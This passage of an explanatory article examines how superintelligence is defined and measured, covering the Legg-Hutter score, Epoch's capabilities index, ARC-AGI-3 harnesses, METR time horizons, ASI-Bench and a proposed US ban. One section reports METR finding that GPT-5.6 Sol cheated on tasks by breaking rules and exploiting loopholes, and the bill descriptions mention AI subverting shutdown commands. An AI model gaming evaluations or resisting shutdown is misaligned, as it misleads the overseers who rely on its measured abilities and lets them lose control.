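| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **X's score** | | | **0.525** | **0.2625** |
| **Y's score** | | | **0.4875** | **0.7125** |

In the first language, X's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, slightly more than Y's. In the reversed language, Y scores almost three times as much as X, although neither agent has changed.

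The choice of language can change the score, because a difference of 10 bits in description length can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example, a difference of only 2 bits was enough. Mathematicians often treat the choice as harmless because any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by no more than the length of the translator. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a description of a billion bits, but differences that small can still matter for the weights.

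Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines, as long as the languages were simple. Eight years later, Hutter co-wrote a much more pessimistic paper. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a version of the score that discounts later rewards, and proved that:

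- for any version of AIXI, there is a language in which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1;
- for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a language in which its score is as close as anyone likes to the maximum;
- an AIXI that uses one language to judge which environments are likely can score close to the minimum when evaluators use another.

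The proof that AIXI can score near zero is fairly simple. Once we know which action AIXI takes first, we can construct an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action and full reward forever after any other. We then choose a language in which this environment has almost all the weight. AIXI's first action loses it all later reward in this environment, so its overall score is near zero.

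The other two results use a similar threat. Leike and Hutter choose a fixed pattern of behaviour and make AIXI expect zero reward forever if it deviates. AIXI then follows the pattern as long as it expects some reward from doing so, and never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These languages are rigged, so the results don't show that two ordinary languages would disagree about any real system. But ruling out rigged languages requires a principled way to pick the acceptable ones, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found one. One idea is to accept only languages with a short translator to and from some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. A rigged language can also have a short translator, at least in one direction. In one construction, a 10-bit translator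 is enough to run the standard language on a rigged one that makes AIXI follow the fixed pattern whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 from doing so.

Some critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but not using Occam's razor to weight those environments. One practical reason to share this doubt is that simple environments aren't necessarily important. Describing a hospital takes far more bits than describing a coin game, so an AI could become much better at running hospitals with almost no effect on its score, unless it also improved elsewhere.

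### What is left if nobody takes the score literally

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use AIXI as the upper limit of their continuum of intelligence, but they don't use the score to measure actual systems. The limit is useful because it implies that even a superintelligence would make mistakes. AIXI itself has to learn from observations, and on average over all computable environments, no system can learn to predict from less data than AIXI does.

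AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues would compare it with the whole process of training a language model, or compare it with the finished model after giving AIXI the same training data. A specialised system may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually wins as the tests become broader.

They also recognise that "all computable tasks" may be too broad for a comparison with humans, and suggest restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". In the three-environment example, the result would then depend on which environments people find interesting.

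| Environments included | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.525 | 0.4875 | X |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.375 | X |
| B and C | 0.075 | 0.3375 | Y |

This again requires choosing tasks, as Bostrom's "domains of interest" does, and including *future* interests requires predicting what people will care about later. Genewein and colleagues also note that removing tasks completely would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees, so AIXI might no longer be the upper limit.

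They mention a less drastic option, which is to keep every task but change the language so that interesting environments have shorter descriptions and therefore more weight. Choosing a language is thus a way of weighting tasks, like choosing the weights for mathematics and memory in a ten-domain test, but harder to see. The Legg-Hutter score can help people think about very general intelligence, but it can't be used to determine whether X or Y is more intelligent until someone decides how much each task matters.

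### Estimating one ability from many tests

Psychologists have used a different approach for over a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called the general factor, or g. If AI systems showed the same pattern, researchers could estimate a general ability from test results without having to imagine every possible task.

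Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Any one benchmark is informative for only a short time. Early models score close to zero, and a few years later every leading model scores close to full marks. Ho and colleagues therefore place models and benchmarks on the same scale, using the formula

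expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. With a slope of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below should score 12%. The formula has the same form as the Elo rating formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

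Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched those scores. This lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, models from the years between that were tested on some of each make the comparison possible.

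The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, a model needs results from at least four benchmarks to get a score, and the index has no maximum.

### Is there one general factor in AI?

The single number predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. When they compared estimated capability with METR's time horizons, the R² was 0.85, while the median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

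This is evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together, but that is partly because newer models tend to be better at most things, as developers train them with more computing power and better methods. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Models released over several years will therefore show a strong general factor even if their abilities have little to do with each other. The comparison with time horizons has the same weakness, since those have also grown over time. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a better test.

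Some differences between companies' models don't fit a single factor. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on different abilities.

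They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data. He used principal components analysis, which finds the few patterns that best account for a large table of results. Two patterns explained most of the differences in scores. One was roughly the general ability that the index measures. The other, which he named "Claudiness", was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. If two numbers are needed to describe the models well, one model can be ahead in coding and another in vision, and which gets the higher overall score depends on the mix of benchmarks.

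That mix matters because of how Ho and colleagues combine results. As in the five-domain example, splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves makes it count about twice as much. They suggest fitting the formula to individual questions instead, but question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

The range of tests also limits what "general" can mean here. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score even if it excels in its own field. Like any average, the index can also hide a weak domain. GPT-5 scores 150, for example, although Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing long-term memories.

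Epoch AI deals with some of this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can have a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. In a comment in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff say they also plan to let people who disagree with the selection choose their own benchmarks. According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has already adapted the method for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. These are sensible ways to use the method, but each requires someone to choose the tasks.

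### Why the index has no human or superhuman mark

The index has an arbitrary zero, as Elo ratings do. Its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would not change any prediction. To get definite values, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

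Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index, but 46% higher on Ho and colleagues' original scale (2.65 against 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Sonnet). Differences in points are more informative. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, though this depends on the formula being right. Small differences may also be noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.93, with a range of about 146.6 to 152.6, so we can't tell from its 0.07-point gap with GPT-5 which model is better.

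No number on this scale represents human capability. Evaluators could try to add one by giving people the same benchmarks, but the formula might fit people badly because the difficulties come from AI models' results. Suppose a set of visual puzzles has a difficulty of 3 and a chemistry exam has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. A person who has never studied chemistry scores 88% on the puzzles and 12% on the exam. The puzzle score corresponds to a capability of 5, and the exam score to a capability of 0. The best compromise is 2.5, which predicts 38% on the puzzles and 62% on the exam, 50 percentage points off on each.

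Translating the index into more familiar terms helps only a little. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but admit that it is hard to say what a system two jumps ahead of today's could do. They also convert capabilities into time horizons, which relate them to how long tasks take people. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 extra points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. But a system that can finish a task that takes a person a week may not do it better than the person.

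Far above the human range, the index also depends on whether people can write hard enough tests. Suppose the hardest benchmark available has 100 questions, a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. A system with a capability of 8 should score 99.3%, and one with a capability of 10 should score 99.9%. The expected difference is less than one question, so a single mistake in the answer key could hide it. To tell these two systems apart, evaluators would need harder questions whose answers they could still check.

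## Does any existing AI system meet a definition of superintelligence?

As of late 2026, nobody has shown that any AI system meets a definition of superintelligence that requires outperforming people at nearly everything. Some other definitions are too vague to settle the question, and for others the answer depends on the test conditions.

Companies release new models faster than outsiders can test them. In *AI #197*, from early December, the newsletter writer thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but found it worse than its predecessors for many practical uses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used ranking in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Most of the detailed evidence concerns slightly older models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

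### Chess engines and AlphaFold

Chess engines beat the best human player by a wide margin, and nobody disputes that winning games is the right measure. But like AlphaGo, they cover too few tasks to count as superintelligent. Good's definition covers "all the intellectual activities" and Bostrom's covers "virtually all domains of interest", so even a perfect chess engine would not qualify.

AlphaFold also fails on task coverage, and whether it outperforms people in its own domain depends on the test conditions. It predicts a protein's shape far better than anyone could from the amino acid sequence alone. Biologists with a laboratory can measure the shape instead, which may take months but usually gives a more reliable answer. AlphaFold's advantage over them is mainly speed and cost.

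### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

General-purpose models attempt almost any task that involves text, images or code, so task coverage rules them out less quickly, and test conditions matter more. A language model on its own only turns an input into an output. The software around it, called a harness, controls which tools it can use, what information it keeps from earlier steps and what happens when a conversation grows too long.

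ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan their moves. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

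| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%.

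Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. OpenAI had already shown how much the software matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes Sol's results after OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its conversations. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

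The choice of figure for comparing Astra with people is less obvious. People can remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning imposes a handicap that no human player had. The adapter is probably closer to human conditions in that respect. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

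The human baseline is also fairly low. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. That puts it ahead of a typical successful player, but ARC Prize didn't compare it with the best puzzle solvers.

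ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It does not claim that Astra has reached this level, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real problems.

### How METR's time horizon works

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it would succeed half the time. A horizon of 10 hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 10 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that such a horizon doesn't mean the model can run for 10 hours.

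METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. R&D World reports that METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
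|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to use Sol for work, since a program that only appears to work is useless. But the rule may underestimate what Sol could do without cheating, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly.

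The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's 50% time horizon. Suppose a test includes only five tasks of about 20 hours, and the model solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate on these tasks is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon could therefore be well below, near or well above 20 hours.

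Even without cheating, five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model that solves three of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Sol's test had over 100 tasks, but according to Transformer the longest take people about a day. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures are therefore extrapolations beyond any task Sol attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks.

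Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay people to do them. A 270-hour task would take one person nearly seven working weeks, and one person's time isn't a reliable baseline. If one programmer needs 150 hours and another needs 400, the task's position on the scale depends on which of them METR hires.

METR nevertheless extended the scale in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length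 of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but estimated human times are weaker evidence than measured ones.

A long time horizon doesn't by itself show that a model is better than people, since a person who reliably finishes a week-long task does better than a model that fails half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on the companies' own work. His criticism covers little of Anthropic's work because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

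### Does ASI-Bench test for superintelligence?

In August 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues released *ASI-BENCH*, a test with superintelligence in its name. It consists of 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics and astronomy to medicine and robotics. In each project, an AI receives data and a scientific goal and has to produce results that a program can score. Zhou and colleagues vary how much help the AI gets while keeping the data, goal and scoring the same.

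In one project, the AI must predict how a complicated two-dimensional pattern will develop. At the first level of guidance, B1, it receives the governing equation and step-by-step instructions for solving it. At B2, it is told only the kind of equation and which types of method might work. At B3, it gets only the data and the goal.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software at its highest reasoning setting, performed best at B3.

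| Level | Help given | Average score | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Method and detailed steps | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| B2 | Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| B3 | Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |

Removing the detailed steps lowers the average by nearly 22 points, but removing the method as well lowers it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, rather than choosing the method. In B4, they added irrelevant information to B3, and the average was almost unchanged at 27.0.

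Test conditions also affected these scores. Raising Sol's reasoning effort increased its B3 score from 40.9 to 51.6. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16.2 across all four levels in Xiaomi's own software and 23.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored almost the same in both of the software setups used to test it, so changing the software doesn't always help.

The test measures less than its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell whether a typical scientist would score above or below 51.6 in the same time. The AIs took less than an hour per task on average, and few scientists could finish such a project that fast. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish superintelligence, because the test compares the AI's work with results that the experts had already produced. A perfect score would show that the AI could match those results without being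 told how.

Zhou and colleagues present ASI-Bench as a way to track progress towards superintelligence, and it is useful for that purpose. It also provides some evidence that the systems it tested are not superintelligent. Experts built a reference solution that ran successfully for every project, so a large group of experts with plenty of time can evidently do the work. The best system got about half marks without the experts' guidance. The experts had an advantage because they designed the tasks and knew the methods, but under a definition that gives people ten years to work on a problem, they would have plenty of time to find a method.

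### Top marks in mathematics, weaker results on judgement

Some of the hardest tests no longer distinguish the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to measure further progress.

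Even published scores on such tests can change. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in Astra's launch post after publishing it. The FrontierMath score given for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that results normally vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run.

The strongest results outside mathematics also come from tasks with clear limits. For example, AI beat expert persuaders in typed conversations, but it had the advantage of writing far more in the same time.

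Models do worse when success is difficult to check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

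The philosophy result is more useful for judging superintelligence because it includes a direct comparison with people. The account of the design task gives no human success rate, and perhaps most people's proposals would have disappointed METR's researchers too. Newsroom America offers a plausible reason for both results. Developers improve models by rewarding success, which is fairly easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an idea was good.

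Performance on physical work is also uneven. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is one task in a controlled setting, and PYMNTS gives no human rate for comparison.

### Who claims that AGI or superintelligence has arrived?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in July that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). The term usually means a point when AI far surpasses people and technological progress speeds up dramatically.

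At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, more cautiously suggested that people might later say AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps with this model (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking. Australian specialists also disputed OpenAI's claim (Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026)). Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the meaning of AGI has slipped since it was a technical term in scientific papers.

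Elon Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he didn't name a model or present specific evidence in the post. But he was replying to a message about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced two days earlier that he and Claude had proved it.

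The proof seems to be correct. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein ran four checks and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library also certified the statement and the proof.

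This is unusually good evidence that AI can contribute to work beyond what human experts have managed. Researchers had attempted the problem for far longer than the ten years that Genewein and colleagues give their hypothetical experts. But this is one problem in one field, and a mathematician worked on it with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge adapted an earlier proof of a similar statement by devising a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Nobody has shown whether Claude could have found the proof without him, so the result doesn't measure what Claude can do alone.

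Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that robots can't come close to doing what an untrained eight-year-old can. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Other users replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carrying passengers drive better than people.

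LeCun's examples matter more under some definitions than others. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so clumsy robots wouldn't prevent a system from meeting it. Genewein and colleagues require superiority in virtually all areas of human activity, which surely include driving and manual work. Musk didn't specify a definition, so he and LeCun could agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether to call them superintelligent.

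### Verdicts on the main definitions

The verdicts below concern the best general-purpose systems with published evidence, except in the row on narrow systems. If a definition allows no exceptions, one clear failure is enough for "not met". Chojecki's AAI-5 is harder to judge because it requires continued self-improvement as well as a lead over expert groups. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast in October 2026 as before, but that estimate covers only part of one condition.

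| Definition | Verdict | Reason or missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Not met | People still do better at scoring philosophical arguments, and the definition allows no exceptions. |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Cannot be decided | It names scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, but gives no tests of them against the best people. |
| Bostrom, 2014, as written | Cannot be decided | It doesn't specify which humans, whose interests or how large a lead. |
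| Bostrom, 2014, counting only typical adults and short tasks with checkable answers | Probably met | Results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 support this, but the reading leaves out most of what people do. |
| Arbital | Not met | It requires a significant lead in every cognitive domain where one is possible. |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Cannot be decided | It doesn't specify how few exceptions "essentially all" cognitive tasks allows, or how large a lead is significant. |
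| Morris and colleagues, Level 5, narrow | Met | Stockfish and AlphaFold qualify, but this level isn't superintelligence. |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5, general | Cannot be decided | There is no agreed task list, and few tests include the best person at each task. |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not met | Experts with enough time can complete the ASI-Bench projects, while the best system tested got about half marks. Driving and manual work are further gaps. |
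| Chojecki, AAI-5 | Cannot be decided | Nobody has published the required comparisons with expert groups in every task family. |
| AI Futures Project | Not met | A system that fails half of week-long software tasks can't fully automate 95% of remote jobs. |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Not met | "Any task humans can do" includes driving in all conditions. |

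## How do forecasts and laws change with the definition?

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be better than people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116.

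### "Every task" and "every occupation"

For the task question, respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For the occupation question, they estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service.

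If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, a machine that is better at every task is also better at every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than 2047.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. An occupation may involve more than a list of tasks. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

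The questions about particular jobs could explain much of the gap. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical ones. Suppose a researcher expects machines to surpass people at five kinds of work in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2090. Machines would then surpass people at most of them by 2035, at 80% by 2040 and at all of them only in 2090. Replacing "all" with "80%" makes the forecast 50 years earlier, although the researcher's expectations haven't changed.

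The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than a year of AI news did. In the 2022 survey, the median dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they were 2047 and 2116. Those shifts of 13 and 48 years are both smaller than the 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates. The gap is only 10 years for early dates, since the researchers gave a 10% chance of machines surpassing people at every task by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The wording therefore matters less to people preparing for the early possibilities than to people who quote the medians. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so the difference between the two answers is now more informative than either date.

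### Forecasts tied to fixed tests

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, avoids some of this ambiguity by naming tests. Two of its best-known questions are about when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will arrive. To qualify for either, a single system has to pass every test listed for that question.

| Ability | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
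| Conversation | Pass for human in a typed conversation | Pass for human in a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences that need common sense to interpret; 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a large exam collection, and 90% on average |
| Learning or programming | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
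| Physical skill | None | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

A system must pass every test, so the forecast date depends on when it can pass the hardest one. A forecaster who expects robots to improve slowly should give a later date for "general" AI, even if they expect AI to do very well on the exams next year. The date may also depend on whether anybody runs the tests. The conversation test for weakly general AI follows the rules of the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since ended, so a capable system could exist for some time before anyone organised a suitable test.

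Neither question is about superintelligence, since a system could meet either list of criteria without greatly exceeding any human. Another Metaculus question asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. To qualify, an AI must be able to do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best people in each field. Fixing the year keeps the human baseline from rising, much as the 2010 date does in Genewein and colleagues' definition. But a system could still qualify by only equalling the best humans at every task.

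### Disagreement about the world and about the word

News reports often pair one source's forecast with another source's definition. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that superintelligence could emerge within 1 to 10 years, but takes its definition from the Future of Life Institute's petition, which refers to outperforming "all humans". It also quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, who says that a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together "would certainly count". In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI only has to automate 95% of remote jobs and outdo the best individual human in them by a set margin. A reader of the article could easily conclude that the project expects AI to surpass all of humanity combined within a decade.

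That definition is easier to satisfy than the 2023 survey's "every task" because it leaves out physical work and allows exceptions, but harder because it requires a large lead, which the survey didn't. We can't tell from the definitions alone which would be met first.

How much a forecast changes with the definition depends partly on how fast AI improves once it is about as good as people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which AIs take over AI research and produce far more capable AIs within months or a few years. If that happened, AI would meet a stricter definition only a little later than a looser one. Suppose one definition sets its threshold 20 points higher than another on some scale of capability. If AI improves by 40 points a year, it will reach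 the two thresholds six months apart, and at 1 point a year it will reach them 20 years apart. The choice of definition therefore matters less to forecasters who expect a sudden acceleration than to those who expect steady progress.

We can ask each forecaster for a date under both definitions to find out how much of their disagreement comes from defining superintelligence differently. Here is an invented example.

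| Event | Priya's forecast | Tom's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at all remote jobs | **2034** | 2038 |
| AI surpasses people at all jobs | 2047 | **2045** |

Priya uses "superintelligence" for the remote-jobs event in the top row and Tom uses it for the all-jobs event below, so their forecasts of 2034 and 2045 seem to be 11 years apart. Their forecasts for remote jobs differ by only four years, and Tom expects AI to reach the all-jobs threshold two years sooner than Priya does. They disagree mainly about how long robotics will take to catch up with software, which the two dates alone don't show.

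### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Unclear definitions are a bigger problem in criminal law than in forecasting. Forecasters can rewrite an unclear question, but US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but it is still a good test of how the definitions would work in law.

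The sponsors described the ban in at least three ways within three weeks. Sanders's office published the earliest wording on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill's full text was not yet public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A one-page summary followed, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The wording changed again in the press release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, available in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

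| Description | Test based on human ability | Test based on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 3 September | Systems that "surpass human intelligence" | Can overthrow human governments, or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| One-page summary | Systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
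| Press release, 23 September | A system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

A system only has to meet one of the tests for the ban to apply. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's own definition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, which is close to the wording of 23 September. The sponsors may have narrowed the ban after the one-page summary or may just have described it differently, but a court would apply the text of the law rather than a press release.

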